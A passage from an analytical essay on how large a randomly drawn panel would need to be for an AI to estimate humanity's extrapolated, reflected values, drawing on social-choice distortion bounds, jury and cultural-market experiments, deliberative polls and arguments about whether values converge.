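Experiments suggest that ordinary cases need much smaller panels than the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues used data on 2,498 Austrians from a 2018 survey and 32,561 Americans from a 1994 one. They computed distances between people from randomly weighted characteristics such as sex and education, and each panel had to find the person closest to everybody. With panels of 1 to 40 people, average distortion fell quickly towards 1. For the Austrian data, even the uncorrected formula would require about 18,900 people for a distortion of 1.1, more than seven times the number surveyed.

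In these experiments, the options were spread out in the same way as the people, and nobody had designed them to mislead a small panel. The distances measured demographic similarity, but two people of the same age and education may want very different things after long reflection. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how loose the bound is than of how many people a panel on reflected values would need.

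A ratio can also hide a loss. Most panels of 1,000 wrongly approve the earlier plan because they miss the one person in 10,000 who opposes it with a strength of 20,000, while everyone else supports it with a strength of 1. In a metric space, accepting and rejecting the plan must then lie at least 20,000 units apart, and the triangle inequality puts every mild supporter about 10,000 units from both. Approving the plan raises people's average distance from the chosen option from 9,999.5 to 10,000.5, a ratio of only 1.0001. The panel's choice was wrong under the earlier accounting but is almost perfect under this one, because the model places nearly everyone far from both options. Anyone who applies these bounds to reflected values has to decide whether that added distance represents a real loss.

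### When there is no list of options

The logarithm of m grows without limit as the number of options grows, but distortion remains bounded. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any lottery that gives everyone the same chance of selection has a distortion of at most 3 − 2n/N. The distance from a person outside the panel to the panel's choice is at most their distance to the best option plus the distance between the two options. The distance between the options is at most twice the panel's average distance from the best option, because the panel's choice is at least as close to its members on average. Averaged over many fair draws, the panel's average distance from the best option equals humanity's, so the expected cost is at most three times the lowest cost.

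This guarantee is practically the same for a panel of one and a panel of 10,000, and in the worst case the larger panel does practically no better. Suppose one option is just over 3 units from everybody and, for every possible panel, there is another option 3 units from that panel's members and 9 units from everyone else. Each panel then picks the option that is 3 units from its own members. The distortion falls to 2 only when the panel includes half of humanity.

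A fixed panel has a worse limit. For any small group named in advance, such as Phlebas's Nobel laureates, Caragiannis and colleagues can construct a case with only two options in which the group's choice has a distortion of nearly 5. A large random panel choosing between two options would have a distortion close to 1.

Few real choices include a separate option for every possible panel. Similar options usually have similar effects, so a panel can learn about many of them at once. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) uses this to handle infinitely many options. (Sortition is selection by lot.) It calls a panel representative if the distribution of its members' views is close to the population's, as measured by the Wasserstein, or earth mover's, distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn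 one set into the other, where work is weight times distance moved.

Suppose half of humanity is at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 and half is at 1. A panel with 44% at 0 and 56% at 1 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 from the population, because moving 6% of its members from 1 to 0 would make it match. A panel with everybody at 0.5 has the right average but a distance of 0.5. Brustle and colleagues prove that a random panel of on the order of (log ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε² people is enough to be within a distance ε of the population on all ℓ such scales, with probability at least 1 − δ.

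They apply this to dividing a budget among m projects. Each person has a cost between 0 and 1 for every possible budget, and a small change in the budget can change that cost only a little. The proof uses a grid of about (1/ε)<sup>m</sup> budgets, spaced so that every possible budget is close to one on the grid. People's costs for each budget on the grid form one scale, and if the panel is representative on all of these scales, its average cost for any budget is close to humanity's. The logarithm of the number of grid points is m log(1/ε), which gives a panel size of the order m log(1/ε)/ε².

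The required sample size now grows in proportion to m, the number of projects, because the number of possible budgets grows exponentially with m. Brustle and colleagues leave the constant unspecified. If it were 1, an error of 0.05 would require about 12,000 people for ten projects and 1.2 million for a thousand. Their lower bound uses a case where projects come in pairs, one project in each pair is slightly more popular, and each person cares about only one project. Each panel member therefore provides evidence about only one pair, so twice as many pairs require about twice as many people.

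The bound applies even if the panel doesn't find its members' best budget. If its choice is 20% worse for them than their best one, the result for humanity is within 20% of the best plus ε, and a larger panel reduces only the ε. A similar result holds for fairness. A budget is in the *core* if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that all its members prefer. With a panel of about the same size, a budget that is in the core for the panel is very probably approximately in the core for the whole population.

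If options are points in a space of dimension t, and a person's dissatisfaction with an option is its distance from them, the required panel size is of the order t log(1/ε)/ε², and at least t/ε² in the worst case. Nobody knows the dimension of the space of human values. If reflected values varied along only a few major axes, a modest panel would be enough even with infinitely many options.

A panel does not always need to be larger when it has more issues to decide. In *Representative Committees of Peers*, Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) study a panel that decides a series of yes-or-no issues by majority vote. They count the decisions that go against each person and add up these counts across the population. The distortion is the ratio of the expected total to the lowest possible total. The number of possible combinations of decisions doubles with each issue, but the distortion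 for a panel of n people is at most 1 + 3.639/√n for any number of issues. This is because each total is a sum over issues, so the ratio of the totals cannot exceed the ratio for the worst single issue. About 1,325 people are therefore enough to keep the expected total within 10% of the lowest possible. A random panel of three has a distortion of 1.316, and a single random person has a distortion of nearly 2.

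This figure is much lower than the 9,700 people needed to estimate a million shares to within 3 points each. The standard is also easier to meet, because the panel can decide some issues wrongly as long as the total loss is not much higher. For large panels, the worst cases are again nearly even splits.

Meir and colleagues also tested a weighted panel, in which everyone outside the panel adds a vote to the member whose views are closest to theirs. With a single issue, this helps a lot, because the vote goes wrong only if the panel contains nobody from the majority. With many issues, it can do harm. A small group of like-minded people may be closer to everybody than anyone else is, and if any of them are on the panel, they receive nearly all the weight. The distortion can then reach at least 9/8 however large the panel is, while an unweighted panel of 1,000 stays below that. No method that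 uses only the distances between people and decides each issue separately has a better worst case than a plain random panel.

They assume that people's views on one issue do not depend on what is decided on others. That assumption is often false for a constitution. Someone might accept a powerful world court only if the charter also protects free speech. If each clause is decided by a separate majority vote, the result could be a charter that almost nobody wants.

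The verdict may also be a set of several options, such as the main values an AI should respect. Kehne studies how many ballots it takes to find k options out of m that represent people fairly. The basic requirement is that whenever 1/k of the population approves the same option, at least one of them also approves something in the chosen set. Ignoring factors that grow slowly with k, on the order of k⁴ log(m/δ) ballots are enough, and some elections need at least k³. Real votes seem to need fewer. Kehne drew samples of 10 to 250 ballots from several city budget votes, including one in Warsaw with 53 projects and 12 winners, and the proportional methods found fair sets with far fewer ballots than the bounds suggest.

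A slightly stricter requirement protects groups of just over 1/(k + 1) of the population, and no number of sampled ballots is enough to meet it in every case. A group's size can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, and a sample cannot reliably show whether the group is above or below it. If an AI must respect every group above some exact size, it has to either accept a small error in that size or count everybody.

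### Disastrous panels

Distortion is an average over draws, but an AI would probably draw only one panel. A uniform lottery could select exactly the 100 people who want something that everyone else would hate, though the chance is negligible. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, the cost of such a panel's choice is (N − n)/n times the lowest possible cost, or about 80 million times for a panel of 100 drawn from humanity.

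Brustle and colleagues calculate how likely a merely bad panel is. Let the typical distance be the average distance between people and the best option, and take any T greater than 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the panel's choice is within T typical distances of the best option if the panel has

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ln(T²/(4(T − 1)))

members. For T = 3, a panel of 79 achieves this with 99% probability, and 235 people reduce the risk to one in a million. By the triangle inequality, the panel's choice then costs humanity at most four times as much as the best option. This holds in every metric space, with any number of options and any number of dimensions.

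The proof uses only each person's distance from the best option, measured in units of the typical distance and capped at T. This places everyone on a line from 0 to T, with the best option at 0 and the bad one at T. The panel picks the bad option only if its members' average position is above T/2, while humanity's average is at most 1. If T is above 2, this requires an unusual draw, and the strongest form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds its probability.

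As T approaches 2, the required panel grows without limit. For T = 2.1, it is about 4,060 people at 99% probability. At T = 2, no panel size works for every population, and Brustle and colleagues construct cases in which the panel's choice is at least that far from the best option in a quarter of draws or more. In the example with a separate option for every panel, the panel's choice is likewise always about twice the typical distance from the best one. Small panels can therefore rule out choices that are several times worse than the best option, but large panels are needed to get a choice that is nearly as good as possible.

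A guarantee that holds for every draw requires changing the lottery. Soroush Ebadian and Evi Micha introduced one method for doing this, Fair Greedy Capture, in 2024.

1. Draw a small ball around every person and let all the balls grow at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains N/n people, rounded up, choose one of them at random for the panel and set the others aside.
3. Repeat this with the remaining people until too few are left to fill a ball, then fill any empty seats by a lottery that keeps everyone's overall chance equal.

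Any large group with similar views fills several balls and so gets several seats. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a panel of at least three members chosen this way never picks an option with more than 127 times the lowest social cost. If a large share of humanity is close to the best option, a similar share of the panel is too, and those members will vote against anything very far away. If only a small share is close to it, even the best option has a high social cost, so the ratio cannot become extreme. The guarantee fails with one or two members because one member with unusual views can hold at least half the votes.

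A factor of 127 is a weak guarantee, although no method could guarantee much less than 5 for every panel it might select. With on the order of ε<sup>−3</sup> ln(m/ε) people, the method's average distortion over draws is at most 1 + ε. This bound on panel size is larger than the one for the uniform lottery. In the experiments, though, the method did better than the uniform lottery on average and had far fewer bad outliers. About 8.3% of the people in the American data had identical characteristics, and uniform panels sometimes included too few of them.

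The main difficulty with Fair Greedy Capture is that it requires everyone's position in the space before it selects anybody. If positions stand for reflected values, the AI would need to extrapolate all eight billion people first, which is the work that sampling was supposed to avoid. It could substitute present-day opinions, religion or nationality, but the factor of 127 would then hold only if these substitutes reproduced the distances between people's reflected values. Brustle and colleagues studied the uniform lottery partly because people's preferences are hard to observe.

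### When reflection invents new options

All these bounds assume that the options, or at least the space they belong to, exist before the lottery. A panel that deliberates for years would invent some options of its own. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the systematic exploration of "large spaces of potential proposals" among the formal questions that deliberation raises.

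If the panel writes its own options, those options depend on its members. A hundred people looking for a charter they can all accept will tend to find one that suits those hundred, which brings the choice closer to the worst case, where there is an option for every panel. One way to keep a guarantee is to count everything the panel could have written. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>1000</sup> possible texts of 1,000 words, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 9,200. The corrected formula then requires 46 million people, or 0.6% of humanity, for an extra cost of 10%.

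Far fewer people would be needed if one panel wrote ten drafts and a second, independent panel chose among them. The list would then be fixed before the second panel is drawn, so the required sample returns to 48,000 people. The drafts might still suit the people who wrote them better than they suit anyone else, but the second panel would at least choose the best of the ten or one nearly as good.

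Neither method helps with an option that nobody on the panel thinks of. Distortion compares the panel's choice with the best option on the list, so a missing option does not count against the panel. In the example with ten people, suppose nobody had proposed the second option. The third, with a social cost of 49, would then be the best on the list, and a panel that chose it would have a perfect ratio of 1, even though its social cost is 26% higher than the missing option's.

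If the AI proposed the options itself, every panel would choose from the same list, regardless of who was drawn. Repeated draws might then agree closely on an option that is worse than one the AI failed to generate, and that error would be a bias rather than a sampling error.

Reflection could also add a dimension to people's disagreements. Suppose their views seem to vary mainly in how they weigh liberty against equality, but long deliberation raises a question about the moral standing of animals that divides people who had agreed on everything else. A panel size calculated for one dimension may be too small for two, and Fair Greedy Capture would have grouped people by the wrong distances. A uniform lottery uses no distances, and Meir and colleagues point out that one can draw a panel this way before anyone knows which issues will come up.

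More options also make it harder for the panel to find its members' best option. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the panel always finds it. Brustle and colleagues allow the panel to fall short, but the shortfall carries over in full to the result for humanity. If large groups are worse than small ones at finding the best option, adding people could reduce the sampling error and still make the verdict worse.

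## What changes when the sampled people deliberate together

The panel sizes in the last two sections assume that each person's views are extrapolated separately. When people deliberate together, the lottery still picks them independently, but their final views are correlated because they all hear the same speeches and may argue with each other for years.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose the verdict is a number, such as the share of the world's resources to reserve for future generations. Call a panel's average verdict over many repeated deliberations its typical verdict. A verdict can be unusual because the panel's typical verdict is unusual or because that deliberation went differently from most. By the law of total variance, the verdict's total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

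If deliberation leaves a panel, on average over many runs, at the mean of what its members bring to it, then typical verdicts vary between panels by σ²/n, as before. Adding the run variance gives

variance of the verdict = σ²/n + τ².

When people deliberate together, what each person ends up valuing depends on who else is in the group, so the between-person variance σ² needs a new definition. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, average a person's outcome over every group of a given size that the person could have joined. We can define σ² as the variance of those averages across people.

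In the earlier example about future generations, σ was 20 percentage points. The next table adds a τ of 5 points, chosen only for illustration.

| Panel size | Standard error from the draw | Standard error from the run | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When each person is extrapolated separately, a sample of 171 people gives a margin of error of 3 points. When they deliberate together, with this run variance, the margin is about 10 points. Adding people barely reduces it, because the effective sample size can never exceed σ²/τ², which is 16 here.

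The formula also covers a choice between two options, coded as 1 and 0. If the same people would choose the first option in 70% of runs, τ² is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

Several kinds of accident contribute to τ². The first speakers can determine which considerations the others discuss. A quarrel or an illness may silence someone who would have changed the outcome. The framing of the opening question also contributes, but only if it varies by chance. If the AI gives every panel the same slanted question, the effect is the same in every run, so it is a bias.

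Early leaders can make the verdict much more variable. Suppose the verdict is a weighted average of the members' views. Its variance is then σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is σ²/n when the weights are equal. If one member of a panel of 100 has half the influence and the others share the rest equally, the verdict varies about as much as the average of four independent people. Doubling the panel barely reduces this variance if one member still has half the influence. The extra variance is part of τ² when an accident, such as speaking first, makes someone the leader. If some people would dominate any panel they joined, it comes from the draw instead, and the first term is larger than σ²/n.

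### Whether run variance shrinks as the panel grows

The formula's second term does not contain n, but τ² may still depend on panel size. Suppose humanity is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and panel members speak one after another. The first gives an honest opinion. Each later speaker repeats a randomly chosen earlier statement with probability c, and otherwise gives an honest opinion. The verdict is the share of speakers who said yes. The table shows its standard error in percentage points.

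| People | No copying | c = 0.25 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 8 billion | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 6 |

When c is below one half, run variance falls roughly as 1/n, so moderate copying only makes the panel act like a smaller one. When c is above one half, the error falls as 1/n<sup>1−c</sup>. For c = 0.9, this is the slow rate from the first section, and eight billion people have about the same error as 71 independent ones. If everyone copies, the first speaker decides the verdict, whatever the size of the panel.

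In this model, chance imbalances among the early speakers fade as long as people sometimes state their own opinions, because each such opinion pulls the total back towards the true split. The imbalances may persist if a clear lead attracts more than its proportional share of followers. The discussion may then settle on either side and stay there, in which case adding more people cannot reduce τ² below some positive level.

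### The design effect

Survey statisticians use a formula for correlated answers when they sample whole households or school classes. Let ρ be the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. The sum of g people's answers has a variance of gσ², plus ρσ² for each of the g(g − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by g² gives the variance of the group's average, (σ²/g) × (1 + (g − 1)ρ). The factor 1 + (g − 1)ρ is the design effect, and dividing the number of people by it gives the effective sample size.

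For 1,000 people in groups of 10 with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so they count as about 526 independent people. If all 1,000 deliberated as one group with the same correlation, they would count as only about 10. The small groups do better because chance events in one group's deliberation are independent of those in the others, which favors splitting people over several panels.

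With the design effect, the variance of the mean for a single group of n people is (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ², where σ² is now the variance of people's final answers. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so ρσ² corresponds to τ² in the two-term model. This assumes that ρ is as high in a group of 1,000 as in a group of 10, which it may not be. In the copying model with c = 0.25, for instance, ρ falls as the group grows.

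Fu and colleagues show that when people join groups at random, their answers start out practically uncorrelated, so any clear correlation afterwards must come from the interaction. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment by Mendelberg and co-authors in which 94 groups of five discussed the most just way to redistribute income. Among women in mixed groups, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 for how long they spoke and how often they raised issues such as the care of children. At 0.39, 1,000 people in groups of five would be equivalent to about 390 people sampled independently. However, these correlations don't show how strongly the groups' conclusions differed.

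Ignoring the correlation between members of the same group makes the results look more certain than they are. Fu and colleagues simulated randomly formed groups of four whose members affected each other. Ranges calculated as if everyone were independent should have contained the true value in 95% of trials, but did so in only 82% to 84%.

### Juries that became less predictable

An experiment on mock juries found that discussion increased the variation between groups. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman recruited 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 juries of about six. Each juror recorded a private judgment before the jury discussed and set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation.

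An average of six independent judgments would have one sixth the variance of a single judgment. But the juries' dollar awards varied more than individual jurors' awards, so by that measure a jury of six counted for less than one independent person. In 21% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest that any member had favoured beforehand.

Schkade and colleagues attribute this to group polarization, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Deliberation made large awards larger and small awards smaller. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), the published version of the study, adds that arguments for higher awards were more persuasive than arguments for lower ones.

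The scale also mattered, because dollar awards have no upper limit and jurors had no reference point for what counts as a severe punishment. In an earlier study by the same three researchers, 899 people judged 28 personal injury cases, and their answers were combined into artificial juries of twelve that never met. These juries largely agreed on how outrageous the defendants' conduct was, on a scale from 0 to 6, but one jury's median dollar award poorly predicted another's. When the Phoenix juries used a bounded scale of punishment, discussion still raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A question about reflected values, such as how many animal lives are worth one human life, might also have no natural scale.

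The oil company Exxon supported the research and, like other large companies, had an interest in limiting punitive damages. The researchers disclosed this and said the conclusions were their own.

The jury results are weaker evidence of a large run variance τ² than they seem, because polarization can amplify sampling error without adding any run variance. Suppose discussion always triples a panel's distance from humanity's average. The variance of the verdict is then 9σ²/n. For six people that is 1.5σ², more than the σ² for a single juror, even if the same six would reach the same verdict every time. For 600 people it is only 0.015σ². A larger panel would reduce the amplified sampling error but might not reduce run variance. Each jury deliberated only once, so the experiment cannot separate the two.

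### Parallel music markets

An experiment on a music website comes closer to measuring run variance because it used much larger groups. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads.

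The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent participants into two halves and measured the same difference between the halves. Shares differed more between the worlds with visible download counts than between the independent halves, and they differed even more in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

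Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is part of the process, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. So even if an AI extrapolating a panel modeled every member perfectly, that may not reduce τ². To predict the outcome, the AI would also need to know every accident that affects the discussion, and in an imagined deliberation there is no fact about which accidents occur.

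Visible counts of other people's choices can also reverse political verdicts. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Macy and co-authors in which partisan groups switched sides on policy issues from one trial to the next, depending on what the first few people chose. A reversal like this is worse than an error of a few points.

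Other evidence suggests that such accidents partly correct themselves. In *Leading the Herd astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants from 2008, Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the favourites. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but some of the best songs recovered. Hashemi and colleagues also cite a 2022 reanalysis of the original data by Van de Rijt, who found that downloads came closer to the songs' independent appeal as more people chose. In their own analysis of those data, the earliest choices predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did only when the songs were listed by popularity. (They also reran the design with language models, most of which followed the crowd more than people do.)

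These results resemble the copying model with c below 1, in which the effect of early luck fades as independent judgments accumulate. It may fade too slowly, though, since several hundred people per world were not enough for the worlds to converge. Choosing a song is also very different from deliberating, because the participants saw only numbers and nobody could explain to them why a popular song was bad.

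### Small groups that stayed close together

Deliberative polls resemble idealized deliberation more closely. The organizers recruit a broadly representative sample, give everyone balanced briefing material and assign people at random to small groups. Participants ask experts questions and answer the same survey before and after deliberating.

*The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, covers three American experiments by Farrar and co-authors (2009) with 3,128 people in 330 groups of 6 to 13. If discussion pulled people towards the views of their group, people in more conservative groups should have become more conservative. The researchers found that the group's opinion influenced members on only 4 of 34 questions. If they tested each question at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce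 one or two such results on average. In two of the experiments, they also varied whether members learned each other's survey answers and how actively the moderator intervened, and neither made a difference.

Two groups with the same starting opinions may still have different conversations, so run variance can be large even if the starting composition has little influence. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups in the United States as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. After adjusting for each group's initial opinion, they found that opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10, in groups whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive than in groups whose statements averaged neutral. The pattern also appeared, somewhat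 more weakly, among people who had not spoken on the topic.

Goyal and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. People may have changed their minds while reading the briefing material and then spoken accordingly. But if what people said did cause the shift, it would produce run variance, because everyone in a room would move with whatever happened to be said there. Larger shifts were correlated with support backed by examples or anecdotes, but not measurably with new arguments. That is slightly worrying for anyone who hopes the outcome depends mainly on which arguments come up, although a missing correlation does not prove that new arguments have no effect.

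Goyal and colleagues also analysed two international polls with control groups, which answered both surveys but did not deliberate. In the first poll, with 6,342 participants and 71 questions about online virtual worlds, disagreement grew on 28 questions and shrank on 43. In the control group, it grew on only two. In the second poll, with 1,529 participants and 44 questions about AI, disagreement grew on four questions and shrank on 40. Deliberation can therefore also raise or lower σ². The changes were typically 10% or less and would alter the required sample size by about the same percentage, which is a small effect compared with that of a large τ².

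The different tasks may explain much of the contrast with the juries and the music markets. Jurors had to agree on one number, which gives a small majority a reason to press the others and the others a reason to give in. The song choosers saw a running score. Participants in the polls gave their final answers in a survey and did not have to agree. To keep τ² small, an AI could copy the polls by hiding the score and collecting answers privately, but it would still need a rule for combining the members' individual views.

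### Better conditions, longer reflection

The participants in these experiments were ordinary people with limited knowledge, and none spent more than a few days taking part. Idealized deliberation would improve on these conditions in ways that should lower τ². With unlimited time, speaking first is less of an advantage, because the panel can return to every point. People who think more clearly may be harder to bully or charm. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to leave out social forces that people would not want included, such as whatever makes trashy television appealing, and domination by loud participants seems another natural candidate.

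Shared facts and arguments should also make the results of different runs more similar. This works best when there is a right answer that people can recognize, but even then it isn't guaranteed. *DeliChess* (2026) analysed 321 cases in which a group discussed a chess puzzle. Some groups adopted a good answer that only a minority had held at first, some found one that nobody had proposed, and some abandoned the best answer they already had. Moral arguments are harder to check than chess moves, which players can test by working through the replies, so a panel may never notice that it wrongly dismissed an argument.

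Longer reflection also gives small differences more time to grow. Suppose chance events shift a panel's verdict by about one point each year, and each year of discussion multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a. If a is 0.5, meaning the panel corrects half of the existing deviation each year, the standard deviation between runs levels off at about 1.2 points. If a is 1, the standard deviation reaches 7 points after 50 years and keeps growing. If a is 1.05, it reaches 36 points after 50 years. Observing a one-day group discussion would hardly help researchers distinguish a factor of 1 from one of 1.05.

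The main question is whether later reflection corrects earlier steps or builds on them. It is likely to correct factual mistakes, since the same evidence is available in every run. Choices about character are different because they change the person who makes the next choice. Yudkowsky points out that uncertainty about what kind of person you want to be may affect millions of other decisions. He also gives an opposite example, in which someone is torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia after becoming a nicer person. The experiments provide no evidence on which effect is stronger over decades.

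A large τ² can also be useful information. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, he wants an early version of the AI to stop or call a programmer rather than guess. On this view, an AI would be wrong to run one deliberation and act on its verdict, even if the panel included everyone.

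### Can a hundred people stand in for eight billion?

Both σ²/n and τ² describe scatter around the average verdict of panels of a given size. Any difference between that average and the average verdict that all of humanity would reach is a bias. The expected squared error around humanity's average verdict is bias² + σ²/n + τ².

One possible cause is the rare argument from the first section, which only one person in 1,000 would think of. Suppose the share of yes answers falls from 60% to 30% once everyone has heard it. The average verdict then depends on the size of the panel.

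| Panel size | Chance that someone thinks of the argument | Average share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 59.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 41% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 30% |

Averaging the verdicts of 10,000 separate panels of 100 would give a very precise 57%, but that is 27 points above humanity's 30%. An AI that supplied the argument itself would remove this cause of the gap, as described in the first section.

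A panel of 100 would still deliberate differently from all of humanity. If everyone may speak for 45 seconds, as on the online platform that Goyal and colleagues studied, 100 people can each speak once in 75 minutes, while eight billion would need about 11,400 years. Even with unlimited time, people in a discussion among billions might rely on newspapers, parties, churches and teachers to decide whom to listen to. A panel of 100 doesn't need most of these institutions, so it might not reproduce their effects on people's values. A minority of one percent of humanity is 80 million people, enough to develop their own philosophy and support each other in it. A panel of 100 would include one of them on average, who might give in after years of being alone in an opinion.

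A small panel's verdict may be better than humanity's. Goyal and colleagues mention a 2007 model by Meirowitz in which people share information truthfully in small groups but may not in larger ones. If that also happened in idealized deliberation, the panel's verdict would still be a biased estimate of what humanity would conclude. Preferring the panel would be a reason to change the target, as with the Nobel laureates.

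There is little direct evidence on how large such a bias would be. In the American experiments that J-PAL summarizes, researchers varied group size at random and found no effect on opinions. But the largest groups were only about twice as big as the smallest, while humanity is 80 million times as big as a panel of 100. The statistical theory does not show how results would change at that scale either. Fu and colleagues keep group size fixed while the population grows, so their methods estimate the average result over all groups of that size.

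Running panels of several sizes to look for a trend can mislead an AI. In the example with the rare argument, panels of 10 and 100 would average 59.7% and 57%, which suggests that size hardly matters. If only one person in a million would think of the argument, even panels of 10,000 would average 59.7%, and the AI could not tell from the results that humanity's verdict was 30%.

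## How convergence or divergence of reflected values changes the answer

The formulas for sample size require a value for the between-person variance, σ², but nobody has measured it for reflected values. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be large or close to zero. A panel of one would be enough if idealized deliberation led everyone to the same values, but if it led each person to different values, there might be no panel of practical size that could find the best option for humanity.

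For a single yes-or-no question, this dispute hardly matters. The earlier figure of 1,067 people for a 3-point margin already allows for an even split, so a planner can use that sample size without resolving the dispute. It matters much more when the panel has to find the best of many possible futures, or when very small groups affect the outcome.

### From one endpoint to eight billion

If everyone's reflected values converge, the AI has to extrapolate only one person, because a second would give the same answer. Phlebas worries that this one person might be a psychopath, which assumes that convergence has exceptions, but a small sample is enough to guard against a few exceptions. Suppose 1% of people end up with values that everyone else rejects. One random person then gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, a majority of three people about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about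 once in 100,000 draws.

Approximate convergence helps almost as much as full convergence. In the earlier example about future generations, reducing the standard deviation from 20 points to 2 would cut the required panel from 171 people to 2.

Reflection might instead sort people into a few stable camps. Perhaps 50% would want as much happiness as possible, 30% would want human life to continue much as it is, and 20% would follow a religious ideal. About 1,420 people are enough to estimate every camp's share to within 3 points with 95% confidence, however many camps there are. That number covers the worst case, which is three equal camps. With more camps, more estimates could go wrong, but the camps are also smaller, so their shares vary less from sample to sample.

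The accuracy the panel needs depends on what the AI does with the result. If the largest camp decides everything, it depends on the margin between the top two camps. If camps can trade, detecting that a camp exists may matter more than measuring its size precisely. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want.

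Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains might work even if only one person in a million has the correct moral view. That would be 8,000 people today. A random panel of 10,000 would include none of them in 99% of draws, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires a panel of about three million. If a panel of 1,000 included one, the group would have a thousand times its proper share of the seats. This would be worrying if that person made threats instead of offers. In an example from Forethought, Alice does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources.

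People with similar values can be harder to reconcile than people with different ones. Annie and Bob both value worship above all but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie may gain more from a bargain with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods. This is a problem for the distance-based bounds on panel size, which treat people with similar values as easy to satisfy together. The distance would have to measure how much Annie loses if Bob gets his way, because a measure of how similar their values look could be badly wrong.

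Finally, there might be **as many endpoints as people**. A panel can still find a good compromise if people's dissatisfaction grows gradually with the distance between the compromise and their own endpoint. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of that distance, and any point in the space of values is available, the best compromise for a group is its members' average position. When a random panel of n people chooses its own average, humanity's total dissatisfaction averages 1 + 1/n times the lowest possible. A panel of ten therefore comes within 10% of the best result on average, whatever the number of dimensions, because an extra dimension adds to the panel's error and to humanity's spread in the same proportion.

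This result depends on people valuing a future somewhat like the one they want. Suppose instead that each person values only their own endpoint. If 800,000 people share an endpoint and nobody else's coincide, the best single choice is the shared one. A panel must include at least two of these people to notice that they agree. A panel of 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of including two, and a panel would need about 47,500 people to have a 95% chance. If only 80 people shared the endpoint, it would need about 470 million for the same chance. But even the best choice would satisfy only one person in 10,000 in the first example and one in 100 million in the second, so dividing up the resources would help people far more than enlarging the panel.

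### Agreement on a core

Yudkowsky expects something between these extremes. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there is a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find, and he later wrote on Arbital that all humans are also unlikely to be implicitly asking the same moral questions. CEV needs only a core of agreement, such as not wanting to be turned into paperclips.

The required panel size then differs from question to question. Suppose an AI acts only on proposals that at least 90% of humanity would support. The table shows how large a panel must be for its level of support to fall on the correct side of 90% in about 95% of draws.

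| True support | People needed |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 50 |
| 92% | 500 |
| 90.5% | 9,300 |

The first row shows how easy such a question is, but it doesn't justify a panel of one for a planner who doesn't know the true support in advance. The AI can instead start with a small panel and add people only for the questions that remain close.

The size of the core may depend on how far the AI extrapolates. The LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* compares a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their ideologies matter little to whether they are polite or arrogant in daily life, somewhat more to how they vote, and a great deal to how they would redesign the universe. One person's paradise would often be hell for the others. Extrapolation makes coherence harder to reach if it gives more weight to these large ideals.

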